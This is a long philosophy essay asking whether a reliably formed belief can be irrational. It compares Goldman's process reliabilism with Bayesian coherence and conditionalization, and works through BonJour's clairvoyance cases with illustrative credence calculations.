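# Bayesian rationality and reliabilism: can a reliably formed belief be irrational?

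## What reliabilists and Bayesians ask of a belief

Reliabilism and Bayesianism are two theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and reasonable belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it was formed in a way that tends to lead to the truth. Bayesians focus mainly on degrees of confidence, and hold that a person is rational if hers obey the laws of probability and change by a fixed rule as she learns things. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, ranks both theories among the most important developments in contemporary epistemology and remarks that philosophers rarely connect them. It is far from obvious that the two theories approve of the same beliefs, even though "justified" and "rational" are close to synonyms in everyday speech.

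### Process reliabilism

The standard version of reliabilism comes from Alvin Goldman. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without relying on notions like "has good grounds", which already assume an answer. He observed that the beliefs we call unjustified come from processes that lead to error much of the time, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, while the beliefs we call justified come from processes that mostly lead to truth, such as perception, memory and good reasoning. He therefore proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it.

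By a process he meant something like a function in mathematics, with mental states as inputs and beliefs as outputs. Memory, for instance, might take in a belief on Monday that Lincoln was born in 1809 and put out the same belief on Friday. A process is a general type and never a single event, because only a type can have a statistical property such as producing truth 80% of the time. (How broadly to describe the type is a hard problem of its own.)

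On the most common reading of reliability, which Beddor (2026) sets out in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a process must produce a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant domain of situations. Reliabilists disagree about the domain. Some count situations close to the believer's own, while others count situations in which conditions are normal for the process. On either view, whether a process is reliable depends on what the world is like. For example, vision is reliable in our world but would not be in a world full of mirages.

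There is also no exact figure for "high". Goldman thought our ordinary idea of justification is too vague to supply one, though he was clear that perfection is unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above one half. Suppose a process yields 1,000 beliefs across the relevant situations and 930 of them are true. If 93% is high enough, all 1,000 beliefs are justified, including the 70 false ones.

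Reasoning needs separate treatment, since even perfect reasoning can lead to false conclusions from false premises. Goldman therefore required only that an inference be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it mostly yields true conclusions when its premises are true. He also required the beliefs it starts from to be justified. His theory is therefore historical. To know whether a belief is justified now, one has to trace how the person formed it, back to processes like perception that do not start from other beliefs.

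The believer does not need to be able to do this tracing herself. Goldman's example is a person who has forgotten the compelling evidence she once had for a belief. She cannot defend the belief, but it is still justified, because good evidence produced it and memory preserved it. Goldman also wanted to allow that animals and young children can have justified beliefs, though they have no views about where their beliefs come from.

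Goldman made one concession to the believer's point of view. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories. Jones keeps believing what he remembers. His memory is reliable, but Goldman judged that these beliefs are not justified, because Jones has evidence that would have led him to give them up if he had used it properly. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer has no other reliable process available which, had she used it as well, would have led her to drop the belief. Process reliabilism in its usual form thus holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and nothing defeats it.

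### Credences and the Bayesian rules

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bayesians accept two basic rules about credences. The first is coherence, which means that credences must obey the probability axioms. If the ways the world might be are divided into possibilities of which exactly one is true, a person's credences in those possibilities must not be negative and must add up to 1. Her credence in any proposition must equal the sum of her credences in the possibilities where it is true, so her credences in p and not-p must add up to 1.

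The second rule, conditionalization, is about change. When a person learns exactly e, and nothing more, her new credence in p should equal her old credence in p given e. In symbols:

new credence in p = P(p | e) = P(p and e) / P(e)

Here P stands for her old credences, and the formula applies only if P(e) was above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the rule as a two-step procedure. She sets her credence in every possibility that conflicts with e to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1.

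Suppose Ada wakes with a credence of 0.3 that it rained overnight. She thinks the pavement has a 0.9 probability of being wet if it rained and 0.2 if it did not, since street cleaners sometimes come by. Then she looks out and sees the pavement is wet.

| Possibility | Ada's credence before | Ada's credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet pavement | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Rain, dry pavement | 0.03 | 0 |
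| No rain, wet pavement | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| No rain, dry pavement | 0.56 | 0 |

The two surviving possibilities had credences of 0.27 and 0.14, which sum to 0.41. Dividing each by 0.41 gives 0.66 and 0.34, so Ada is now about 66% confident that it rained. Their ratio hasn't changed, which seems right, because the pavement is wet in both.

Bayes' theorem gets to the same number by a shorter route:

P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet) = 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

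Bayes' theorem and conditionalization are easy to confuse. The theorem follows from the probability axioms and the definition of conditional probability, and it relates credences that Ada holds at one time. Conditionalization is a norm for how she should revise her credences when she gets new evidence. She could break it even if her credences were coherent both before and after the revision.

Bayesians defend both rules with arguments about sure losses in betting and about accuracy. The rules leave open where Ada got her prior of 0.3, the credence she held before this piece of evidence. It presumably rests on earlier evidence, and tracing that back far enough leads to an ur-prior, a credence held before any evidence. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent ur-prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over possibilities when there is no reason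 to favour one.

A credence of 0.66 is neither true nor false, so philosophers mostly use two other measures to compare credences with the facts.

Calibration is the match between a person's credences and the frequencies with which the propositions are true. If someone is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the propositions to which they give credence 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other credence. *Ramsey's Reliabilism* (Tang 2025) takes the standard illustration from Bas van Fraassen, in which a weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated over a year if, for every probability of rain she announced, it rained on that proportion of the days for which she announced it.

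The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are therefore better. If it is raining, a credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.01 and a credence of 0.2 scores 0.64.

### From credences to beliefs

Goldman's theory is about beliefs and the Bayesian rules are about credences, so we need a connection between the two before we can ask whether their verdicts conflict. The simplest connection is a threshold. On this view, believing a proposition just is having a credence in it above some level, say 0.9, so the belief is rational exactly when a credence that high is rational. Philosophers often call this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. With a threshold of 0.9, Ada's evidence makes it rational for her to lean towards thinking that it rained, but not to believe it.

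Hájek and Lin (2017), in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?*, list well-known problems with the threshold view. Any threshold looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a credence of 0.901 should differ in kind from one of 0.899. Another problem involves conjunction. Many philosophers think that someone who rationally believes several things may rationally believe all of them together. But if ten unrelated propositions each have a credence of 0.95, each clears a threshold of 0.9, while the credence that all ten are true is only about 0.60.

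Reliabilists have a version of the conjunction problem too, so it damages a comparison of the two theories less than it seems to. Goldman conceded in a note that a long series of fairly reliable processes may be extremely unreliable as a whole, although his principles count its final output as justified. If ten independent steps each go right 95% of the time, all ten go right about 60% of the time. The threshold view only has to work here in clear cases, where a person's evidence supports a credence far too low for belief.

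There is a second difference between the theories, which no choice of threshold will remove. A person can have good grounds for a belief without holding it on those grounds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arthur justifiably believes two things that together entail p. He also believes p, but he believes it because he wants it to be true, not because he inferred it from the two premises. His belief in p is unjustified even though he has excellent grounds for it. Epistemologists say that he has *propositional* justification (good support for p, whether or not he uses it) without *doxastic* justification (a belief that rests on that support).

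Goldman's theory is primarily a theory of doxastic justification, so the causes of a belief matter a great deal in it. The Bayesian rules have no such causal element. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's credences should change "as if" she had zeroed and rescaled them, and any other procedure with the same effect is acceptable. If Ada had arrived at 0.66 by wishful thinking, and her other credences had come to fit it by the same luck, she would still satisfy the two rules. So when someone calls a belief "rational" in the Bayesian sense, we can ask whether they mean that the person's evidence supports it or that she holds it because of that evidence.

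### One belief or the whole system

Reliabilists can judge a single belief by looking into its history, but Bayesians usually cannot judge beliefs one at a time. Hájek and Lin imagine someone with credence 0.6 in p and 0.3 in not-p. The two credences are incoherent because they do not add up to 1, but Hájek and Lin observe that Bayesians have shown very little interest in which of them is irrational. An argument from "her credences are incoherent" to "this belief of hers is irrational" therefore needs an extra step. If a person's views about medieval history are slightly incoherent, for example, it would be harsh to hold that against her belief that there is a dog outside the window.

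Reliabilists and Bayesians also differ over internalism, the view that justification depends only on what is within the believer's mind or reach. Externalists think that it can also depend on facts outside it. Process reliabilism is externalist, since whether vision is reliable is a fact about eyes, light and the surroundings that nobody can establish by reflection alone. Bayesians, according to Hájek and Lin, are almost all internalists about rationality, to the extent that they think in those terms. Beddor finds the same outlook in how Bayesians show that conditionalizing maximizes expected accuracy, since they calculate the expectation with the person's own credences, even if those credences are wildly unreliable. Some recent Bayesians accept externalist accounts of what a person's evidence is, but Beddor notes that even they mostly remain internalists about what it is rational to believe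 given that evidence.

The actual reliability of a process is how often it yields truth across the relevant situations, whether or not the believer knows this rate. Its expected reliability is how often the believer's credences imply that it does. Suppose a woman's guesses of strangers' ages fall within three years of the truth 90% of the time, but nobody has told her so, and her credences imply a success rate of 50%. A reliabilist starts from her actual reliability of 90%, and a Bayesian from her expected reliability of 50%.

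History matters to Bayesians in one limited way, because conditionalization links today's credences to yesterday's. Goldman described a similar view, which he called "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism", and set it aside. If a person starts with some unjustified beliefs and reasons from them impeccably, he does as well as anyone could expect given where he started, and Goldman admitted that it is tempting to call him justified. He thought that this kind of justification had less to do with knowledge, which requires the whole history to be sound. A subjective Bayesian who starts with a strange ur-prior and conditionalizes is in much the same position, because every step is in order and the starting point is exempt from criticism.

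### Ramsey's two standards

Both ideas appear in "Truth and Probability", an essay the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Bayesians know it as a founding text because it contains an early argument that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. Reliabilists tend to cite a short note from 1929 instead, in which Ramsey defined knowledge as belief that is true, certain and "obtained by a reliable process". Tang argues that they have overlooked the last part of the 1926 essay, where Ramsey gave a reliabilist account of reasonable belief and, in more detail, of reasonable degrees of belief.

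Ramsey starts from the idea that the human mind works by general habits. We can judge a single opinion directly only by whether it is true. When we call it reasonable, we are extending to it our approval of the habit that produced it, and we approve of habits that lead to truth. In his best-known example, a person concludes that every yellow toadstool he sees is unwholesome. Ramsey argued that, since the person will think the same way about all yellow toadstools, it is in general best for his degree of belief to equal the proportion of them that really are unwholesome. Likewise, he held that the right degree of confidence in a certain kind of memory feeling depends on how often events of the sort remembered actually took place.

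This is a calibration standard, and Tang stresses that it is externalist. In both examples, Ramsey mentions only the frequencies themselves, so the person with the toadstools does not need to have counted them. Some readers have nonetheless taken Ramsey to mean that credences should fit *known* frequencies.

Ramsey cared about habits that lead to truth because beliefs guide action, and he held that a belief is useful for that purpose when it is true. He extended this idea to degrees of belief. If someone acts on a credence of m/n in a long run of similar cases, and the proposition is true in m out of every n, her actions will serve her best over the whole run.

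Ramsey's two standards can conflict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of yellow toadstools are unwholesome and 60% of toadstools under oak trees are wholesome. A forager has the habit of being 0.7 confident that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, and the habit of being 0.6 confident that a toadstool under an oak is wholesome. Each habit matches the actual frequency. When she finds a yellow toadstool under an oak, she follows both habits, and her credences in "unwholesome" and "wholesome" add up to 1.3. Ramsey could reply that an ideal person would have a single, better habit that took both colour and place into account. That seems right as advice, but her credences still fail his test for coherence even though each one, judged by the habit that produced it, passes his test for reasonableness.

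The forager's problem is how two credences fit together, but a sharper problem concerns a single belief. Suppose someone believes p through a process whose actual reliability is high, but her belief is not epistemically rational, that is, not reasonable given her own evidence and perspective. Her evidence might support only a modest credence in p. Hájek and Lin point out that it sounds very odd to call a belief justified and irrational. Perhaps such a belief is impossible, or irrationality always works as a defeater, or the phrase only sounds odd because we seldom need to separate the two words. Can a belief be reliably formed yet epistemically irrational, and if so, is it justified?

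## The case that a reliably formed belief can be irrational

The best-known argument that a reliably formed belief can be irrational comes from Laurence BonJour's 1980 article "Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge", and he returned to it in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. BonJour objected that, if externalism is true, a person can be "ever so irrational and irresponsible" in accepting a belief, given how things look to him, and still be justified. Wallis rejects the argument in *Internalism and Irrationality* but calls BonJour's examples arguably the most thorough treatment of this criticism in the philosophical literature.

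### Four clairvoyants

BonJour's immediate target was David Armstrong, who had compared perceptual beliefs to the readings of a thermometer. On Armstrong's view, a basic perceptual belief is justified if a law of nature guarantees that the person would not have it unless it were true. The person does not need to know anything about the law. Goldman's theory is more lenient, because it allows a reliable process to make some mistakes. BonJour's objection applies to both theories, since neither requires the believer to have any idea that she is reliable.

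To test these theories, BonJour needed examples of people whose beliefs are reliably formed but have nothing else in their favour. Ordinary perception does not supply clear examples. If a woman sees a train coming into a station, we take for granted that she knows she is looking at it and that her eyes are good. Zalabardo (2006) points out in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that this assumption may keep influencing our verdict even after we are told to drop it. BonJour chose clairvoyance instead because few of us would assume that a clairvoyant has good evidence for trusting her hunches.

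His four main characters are all reliably clairvoyant, and all come to believe that the President is in New York City. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) describes each of them. Samantha believes she is clairvoyant, though she has no reasons for or against thinking so, and she disregards good evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper believes he is clairvoyant despite many failed attempts to confirm his power. Maud believes she is clairvoyant although her friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists.

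BonJour thought all three are irrational. An externalist can agree by also requiring that the person have no good reasons to think her belief is false, which rules out Samantha, and no good reasons to think beliefs of this kind are unreliable, which rules out Casper and Maud. Goldman's condition about defeaters has much the same effect, since all three, like Jones with his childhood memories, disregard evidence that should have changed their minds.

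BonJour designed the character Norman to satisfy the extra conditions. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. He has no other evidence about where the President is. Nothing seems to defeat his belief, so process reliabilists apparently have to call it justified.

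One convincing case would be enough for BonJour's purposes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarks about objections of this type that nobody ever thought externalism goes wrong in every possible case, only in some.

### The dilemma about Norman

BonJour appealed to our reactions, but he also argued that Norman is irrational whatever Norman thinks about his own powers. Beddor sets out the reasoning.

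Suppose that Norman believes he is clairvoyant, and partly on that basis thinks the President is in New York. He has no reason to believe that he is clairvoyant, or even that clairvoyance is possible. BonJour thought it obviously irrational for Norman to believe he is clairvoyant, and concluded that his belief about the President is irrational too, because it rests on that belief.

Now suppose Norman does not believe he is clairvoyant. Then his belief about the President ought to puzzle him, because as far as he can tell, he could not have found out where the President is. BonJour held that this is a sufficient reason for Norman to regard the belief as "an unfounded hunch" and to stop accepting it. If he keeps believing it anyway, he is irrational.

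In 2003 BonJour retold the story with a clairvoyant called Amanda, whose beliefs come to her "spontaneously and forcefully" and who has never checked whether any of them are true. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, quotes his verdict that, as far as Amanda can tell, these beliefs have the same status as "a stray hunch or arbitrary conviction". I think this is the most persuasive way to put the argument. A person with a worthless hunch could feel just as convinced as Amanda or Norman and have just as little evidence, and we would readily call him irrational for believing it.

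Keith Lehrer's 1990 example of Mr Truetemp makes no mention of clairvoyance, which some readers may suspect is the word they are reacting to. An experimental surgeon implants a tiny device in Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature very accurately and causes him to think of the right figure, which he accepts without reflection. He is slightly puzzled about why he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never looks at a thermometer. One day he accepts that it is 104 degrees, and it is.

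Lehrer concluded that Truetemp does not know the temperature, because he cannot tell where the thought came from and is unaware that his temperature thoughts are nearly always right. A thermometer connected to a brain is not paranormal, so distaste for the paranormal cannot explain this verdict. But the verdict is about knowledge, so it supports BonJour's case only if Truetemp fails to know because his belief is unjustified.

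### From irrational to unjustified

BonJour concluded that Norman's belief is "epistemically irrational and irresponsible, and thereby unjustified". The inference to "unjustified" is a separate step. Someone could agree that Norman is irrational and still think his belief is justified, if they take "justified" to mean a different, more external kind of success.

BonJour's own usage leaves hardly any room for this reply. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* notes that in his 2003 discussion "to have a reason" and "to be justified" are basically equivalent. If that is what "justified" means, then Norman is not justified, because he lacks reasons. But a reliabilist need not accept this usage, so BonJour needed independent support for the step, and he offered several considerations.

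The most direct argument is about duty. BonJour held that we have an epistemic duty to reflect critically on our beliefs, and that doing so rules out believing things that, as far as we know, we have no reliable way of finding out. Hauptli observes that this raises the question of whether we control our beliefs. If Norman cannot help believing his hunch, it seems unfair to accuse him of neglecting a duty. BonJour answered that a person can at least set such a belief aside over the long run and avoid reasoning or acting on it.

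He also drew an analogy with ethics. Suppose the right action is the one with the best consequences, and someone performs that action while believing and intending that it will do harm. BonJour thought we would not call the agent morally justified, because we also care about how the action looked from her point of view. He claimed we should treat beliefs the same way. The analogy fits Samantha better than Norman, who has no reason to think his belief is true but does not think it is false.

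BonJour's example of Cecil seems to me better support. Cecil is a historian who answers a question correctly by reliable historical methods. He also owns a crystal ball that generally gives right answers to such questions, but would give the wrong answer to this one. Goldman's condition about defeaters implies that Cecil's belief is unjustified, because another reliable process available to him would have led him to drop it. This verdict is hard to accept if Cecil has no reason to trust crystal balls. But if the ball's unsuspected reliability cannot count against Cecil's belief, why should the unsuspected reliability of clairvoyance count in favour of Norman's?

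BonJour conceded that his criticisms are "entirely ineffective" against externalists who give up the traditional idea of justification and do not claim that beliefs like Norman's are reasonable. He thought this would be a large concession for externalists to make. They had hoped to solve an old problem about justification, that every reason seems to need a further reason, and he argued that those who abandon the traditional idea have only changed the subject. Whether Norman's irrationality makes his belief unjustified therefore depends on what we want "justified" to mean, but we can assess whether he is irrational without settling that.

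### Norman's hunch in numbers

A Bayesian can make the charge of irrationality more precise by calculating how confident Norman should be that his hunch is right. A search found no published calculation of this kind for Norman's case, so the figures below are invented. The closest example it found is from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers experimental results that are 19 times more likely if extrasensory perception exists than if it does not. He points out that someone who starts with a tiny credence in extrasensory perception should become about 19 times more confident in it, but still be almost certain that it does not exist.

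Suppose that Norman regards 50 cities as equally likely places for the President to be. If he is clairvoyant, his hunches are right 99% of the time. If he is not, a hunch is an idle guess, and is right one time in 50, or 2% of the time. Let c be his credence that he is clairvoyant. His hunch could be right because he is clairvoyant and his power has worked, which has a probability of 0.99 × c, or because he is not clairvoyant and has guessed correctly, which has a probability of 0.02 × (1 − c). Adding these together:

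credence that the hunch is right = 0.99c + 0.02(1 − c) = 0.02 + 0.97c

This uses the value of c from before the hunch, so it assumes that getting the hunch is not evidence of clairvoyance. The content of the hunch is indeed no evidence if all the cities are equally likely and a clairvoyant's rare mistakes are spread evenly over them, because clairvoyants and guessers are then equally likely to come up with New York. Having a hunch at all could be evidence, since clairvoyants might have more hunches than other people. But even if they had ten times as many, a single hunch would only raise c from one in a million to about one in 100,000.

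If c is one in a million, Norman's credence that the President is in New York should be about 0.02, almost exactly what it would have been without the hunch. If c is 0.5, his credence should be 0.505, about the same as his credence that a coin will land heads. His credence should reach 0.9, the threshold we have been using for belief, only if c is at least (0.9 − 0.02) / 0.97, or about 0.907.

The last figure, c, needs the most scrutiny because it is not obvious what it should be for someone in Norman's position. One in a million might be reasonable for a person who knows about the poor record of professed clairvoyants, but BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence either way. Still, the exact value makes little difference to the argument. Norman could give himself a 50% or even 80% chance of being clairvoyant and still fall short of belief. To reach it, he would have to be more than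 90% sure, without any evidence, that he had the power.

We can also think of c as a proportion. Suppose 1,000 people have equally compelling hunches about where the President is on various days, and one of them is clairvoyant, but none of them can tell which one. If they all believe their hunches, we should expect about 21 of the beliefs to be true, 20 of them by luck. A reliabilist may say that the clairvoyant is justified and the other 999 are not, but nobody in the group can use this to decide whether to believe a hunch.

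BonJour made a similar point without numbers. According to *Externalism and Conditional Reasons*, he objected in 2003 that externalism gives a person only a conditional reason, which is useless unless she also has a reason to think the condition is met. In Norman's case, 0.99 is his credence in the hunch conditional on his being clairvoyant. He can rely on that figure only to the extent that he has grounds for thinking he is clairvoyant.

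Norman could get such grounds by looking up where the President was. His hunch had a probability of 0.99 of being right if he is clairvoyant and 0.02 if he is not. If he finds that it was right, conditionalizing on that multiplies the odds on clairvoyance by 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5. Each further success multiplies the odds by the same factor if the successes are independent.

| Independently checked successes | Credence that he is clairvoyant (c) | Credence in his next hunch |
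|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.99 |

Five successes are enough to move Norman from near-certainty that his hunches are worthless to a reasonable belief in the next one. His hunches were 99% reliable all along, so a reliabilist who ignores defeaters would give the same verdict on his first hunch and his sixth. A Bayesian would say that believing the first was irrational and believing the sixth was rational, and I find it hard to deny that this difference is real.

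A long enough record can overcome almost any doubt. *Miracles and why not to believe them*, an online forum post, describes test results for a supposed psychic who succeeded about 25% of the time at a task where chance would give 20%. The run was so long that the probability of getting these results by chance was about 3 in 10^139. Given these figures, anyone who considers only chance and psychic power as explanations has to accept psychic power, unless her prior for it was almost unimaginably small.

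In reality, a careful person would include other explanations, such as trickery or a leak of information. These would make less difference to Norman than one might expect, because whether he should trust his next hunch depends on whether his hunches are reliable, not on what makes them reliable. If his hunches are right because a friend whispers the President's schedule to him while he sleeps, he is wrong to think that he is clairvoyant, but he is still right to trust the next hunch as long as the whispering continues.

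### Expected and actual reliability

In the model, Norman's credence in a hunch always equals the expected reliability of his hunches, which is the average of the two success rates he thinks possible, 0.99 and 0.02, weighted by his credence in each. If he thought other rates were possible, such as 60% for a weak power, he would include them in the average in the same way. His actual reliability, 99%, is included only as one of the rates he considers possible, so the fact that it is the true rate doesn't affect his credence in the hunch.

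The two theories differ over Norman by almost as much as they could. Reliabilists use his actual reliability, which is 99%, while Bayesians use the reliability he should expect, which is 2% if c is one in a million.

Bayesians and reliabilists both value accuracy, but they can't settle their disagreement by asking which policy would make Norman's credences more accurate, because that question also has two answers. Suppose he can either trust his hunches, with a credence of 0.95 in each, or treat them as guesses, with a credence of 0.02 in each. The Brier score measures inaccuracy, so a lower score is better.

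| Norman's policy | Average Brier score he should expect | Average Brier score in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Trust each hunch (0.95) | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Treat each hunch as a guess (0.02) | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The middle column uses Norman's own view that 2% of the hunches are right, and the last column uses the true rate of 99%. Trusting the hunches is actually much the better policy, although it is much the worse one on Norman's estimate. The usual Bayesian arguments from accuracy would not persuade a reliabilist, because they rely on figures like those in the middle column. But the reliabilist's advice is hard for Norman to follow, because he would need to know the figures in the last column.

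BonJour supposed that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and that he has to bet on one of his two beliefs. BonJour said it would be rational for Norman to bet on the Attorney General. We can add figures to his example by supposing that the ordinary evidence makes it 90% likely that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and that a winning bet pays $100. From Norman's perspective, the bet on the Attorney General is worth $90 and the bet on the President is worth $2. But over many such bets, the ones on the President would pay $99 each on average, so he would do better to bet on his hunches.

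An onlooker who knew about Norman's power should bet that the President is where Norman believes he is. BonJour accepted this and said that the onlooker could use Norman as an instrument, like a thermometer, but that Norman is not in a position to use himself this way. Ramsey valued reliable habits because they guide action well, and from the onlooker's point of view Norman's habit of trusting hunches is excellent. But Norman has to choose his own bets, and he can only use the probabilities he has.

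### The other cases in the model

The calculation changes in different ways for BonJour's other characters. Samantha's evidence is about the President, so it changes her starting credences about which city he is in. Suppose that news reports have made her 99.9% confident that he is in Washington, and that she spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the other 49 cities, which gives New York a credence of about 0.00002. Even if she were certain that she was clairvoyant, with hunches that are right 99% of the time, her hunch that he is in New York should raise this to only about 0.09, because such a hunch is about ten times as likely to be a false one, with the President in Washington, as a true one. So Samantha should not believe her hunch, whatever she thinks of her powers.

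Casper's evidence is about himself, and it lowers c, his credence that he is clairvoyant. A hunch fails 1% of the time if he is clairvoyant and 98% of the time if he is not, so each checked failure divides the odds on clairvoyance by 98. If c starts at 0.5, then after two failures it should be about 0.0001, and his credence in his next hunch should be back to about 0.02. A success multiplies the odds by only 49.5, so one failure slightly more than cancels one success.

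Maud's evidence lowers c as well, but it comes from what she has heard about clairvoyance in general, not from her own record. If she also starts with a c of 0.5, and her friends' evidence is 1,000 times more likely if nobody is clairvoyant, c should fall to about 0.001 and her credence in New York should be about 0.021.

Truetemp is like Norman, but his guesses have a better chance of being right, because people have some idea of the temperature even without a device. Suppose that an ordinary guess is right to the degree 10% of the time. If Truetemp thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that he had a device, he should give his thought about 104 degrees a credence of only about 0.1. Each success he checked against a thermometer would multiply the odds that he had one by 9.9, and he would need seven successes to reach a credence of 0.9. His continual thoughts about the temperature might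 also suggest something unusual, so one in a million may be too low. Still, he would need a c of nearly 0.9 to be entitled to belief, and a vague sense of puzzlement would not raise it that far.

The model also explains why someone who condemns Norman can approve of ordinary perception. BonJour insisted that his standard was completely general, and he challenged externalists to say why reliability alone should be enough for sight if it is not enough for clairvoyance. For most adults the question does not arise, because they have checked their eyesight against touch and other people's reports thousands of times. The expected and actual reliability of their eyesight are both high, so the two theories are hard to tell apart in everyday cases. This may be why BonJour had to use such unusual examples.

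### A Norman who trusts himself

So far we have assumed that Norman doubts his power, or at least is not very confident of it. Suppose instead that c has been 0.95 for as long as he has had any opinion on the subject, though he has no evidence for this. When he gets the hunch, his credence that the President is in New York should be 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.94, which is high enough for belief. His credences are coherent, and he has conditionalized on everything he has learned.

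This Norman satisfies both Bayesian rules, and his belief is reliably formed. Yet BonJour meant the dilemma to cover him too, since he believes without any grounds that he is clairvoyant. The two sides of the dilemma therefore involve different faults. The Norman who doubts his power but believes his hunch violates the Bayesian rules, whereas anyone who wants to call the confident Norman irrational has to say that his prior was unreasonable.

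Coherence alone does not show that the doubting Norman should give up his high credence in New York, but conditionalization does if we know his history. If c is one in a million and his credence in New York is 0.95, his credences are incoherent, but he could make them coherent by raising c to about 0.96. Before the hunch, however, his credence in New York on the supposition that he had such a hunch was 0.02, and he has since learned only that he had it. His credence in New York should therefore be 0.02, and he may not raise c to accommodate a credence of 0.95.

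The case of the confident Norman shows that a Bayesian who agrees with BonJour on both sides of the dilemma needs a limit on reasonable priors. Subjective Bayesians do not accept such a limit, so they have to say that this Norman is rational. The limit can be modest: it only has to rule out being more than about 90% sure, without evidence, that one's hunches are almost always right. It can leave open whether the right prior is one in a million or one half.

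But the limit has to ignore whether the hunches are actually reliable. Beddor has proposed judging a person's earliest credences by how accurate they are in situations like her own. Norman's confidence in his clairvoyance might do very well by that test, because he is in fact clairvoyant. A man with no such power could have the same prior and the same hunch. If he is irrational to be 95% confident and Norman is not, they differ because of something neither could detect, which is what BonJour originally objected to.

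## The reliabilist answer to the clairvoyance cases

Few reliabilists have given up their theory because of Norman. Many agree that something is wrong with his belief, and they try to explain what it is while keeping the core of reliabilism. They think this is worth doing because the theory works well elsewhere.

### What reliabilism explains

Reliabilism gives the expected verdict on clear examples, counting beliefs from vision and memory as justified and beliefs from wishful thinking as unjustified. Beddor points out that this is only weak support for reliabilism by itself. Evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it, sort these examples the same way, because seeing something usually gives us evidence for it and wishing does not.

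Reliabilists explain better than evidentialists why we care about justification. We want our beliefs to be both true and justified, and it would be odd if these two wishes were unrelated. Reliabilism connects them by counting beliefs as justified when they are formed in ways that mostly lead to truth. Evidentialists can answer that well-supported beliefs are likely to be true given the evidence. But if support depends only on what is in the believer's mind, as many evidentialists think, she could meet their standard and still be wrong far more often than right.

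Reliabilism also offers a simple answer to scepticism. A sceptic argues that you cannot be justified in believing that you are sitting in a chair, because you cannot rule out that an evil demon is giving you the illusion of one. Reliabilists reply that if your senses are in fact reliable, your belief is justified even though you cannot rule out the demon. One might object that we cannot tell whether our senses are reliable. Beddor answers that the sceptic thinks justification is impossible whatever the world is like, and that this is false if reliabilism is true and the world is roughly as we take it to be.

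Conditionalization alone does not supply an answer like this. You are almost certain to have the experience of sitting in a chair whether you are in one or a demon is producing the illusion. The experience therefore raises the probability of both hypotheses by about the same factor and leaves their ratio roughly unchanged, so a Bayesian who dismisses the demon has to give it a low prior probability. However, the reliabilist's answer depends on the claim that a believer can be justified without any assurance that she is reliable, which makes it harder to deny that Norman, who has no such assurance, is justified.

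Another major motive for reliabilism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the hope of explaining justification without terms like "evidence" or "reasonable" that themselves need explaining. Beddor compares this to how physicists explained temperature as average kinetic energy. A subjective Bayesian might try something similar by defining evidential support in terms of a person's own credences, since these are just psychological states. But suppose someone starts out certain that space invaders live among us and that we need tin hats for protection. No evidence consistent with this can lower her credence, so the definition implies that her evidence always supports her belief. The obvious fix is to count only reasonable credences, but then "reasonable" needs explaining.

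Finally, reliabilists can easily credit young children and animals with justified beliefs, which is hard for anyone who requires believers to assess their own evidence. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, review studies of when children learn to make such assessments. In one experiment with a hiding game, when children correctly claimed to know something, those under five justified the claim well only 23% of the time, compared with 85% for those aged five to seven. In another, only about 15% of five-year-olds and 50% of seven-year-olds could correctly explain how they had picked out the information they needed. Yet a much younger child who sees a toy go into a red box will believe it is there and change her mind if she finds the box empty.

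Melis and Blakey conclude that a child like this is already rational, because she responds to her evidence even though she cannot identify or assess it. By "rational" they do not mean that she obeys the probability axioms. Their conclusion is a problem for BonJour's demand for critical reflection, but not for every opponent of reliabilism, since some internalists also allow people to respond to evidence without reflecting on it. It also does little to show that Norman's belief is rational, because he has only his hunch, while the child has seen where the toy went.

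### The signs a power would leave

Goldman answered BonJour in his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*. BonJour had stipulated that Norman has no evidence for or against his being clairvoyant, and Goldman found this hard to imagine. If Norman had such a power, he would surely have noticed that he had beliefs he could not account for, and that most of them turned out to be right when he checked. Since nothing like this has happened, he ought to conclude that he apparently has no such power. On this view, Norman's belief is unjustified because he has counter-evidence that defeats it.

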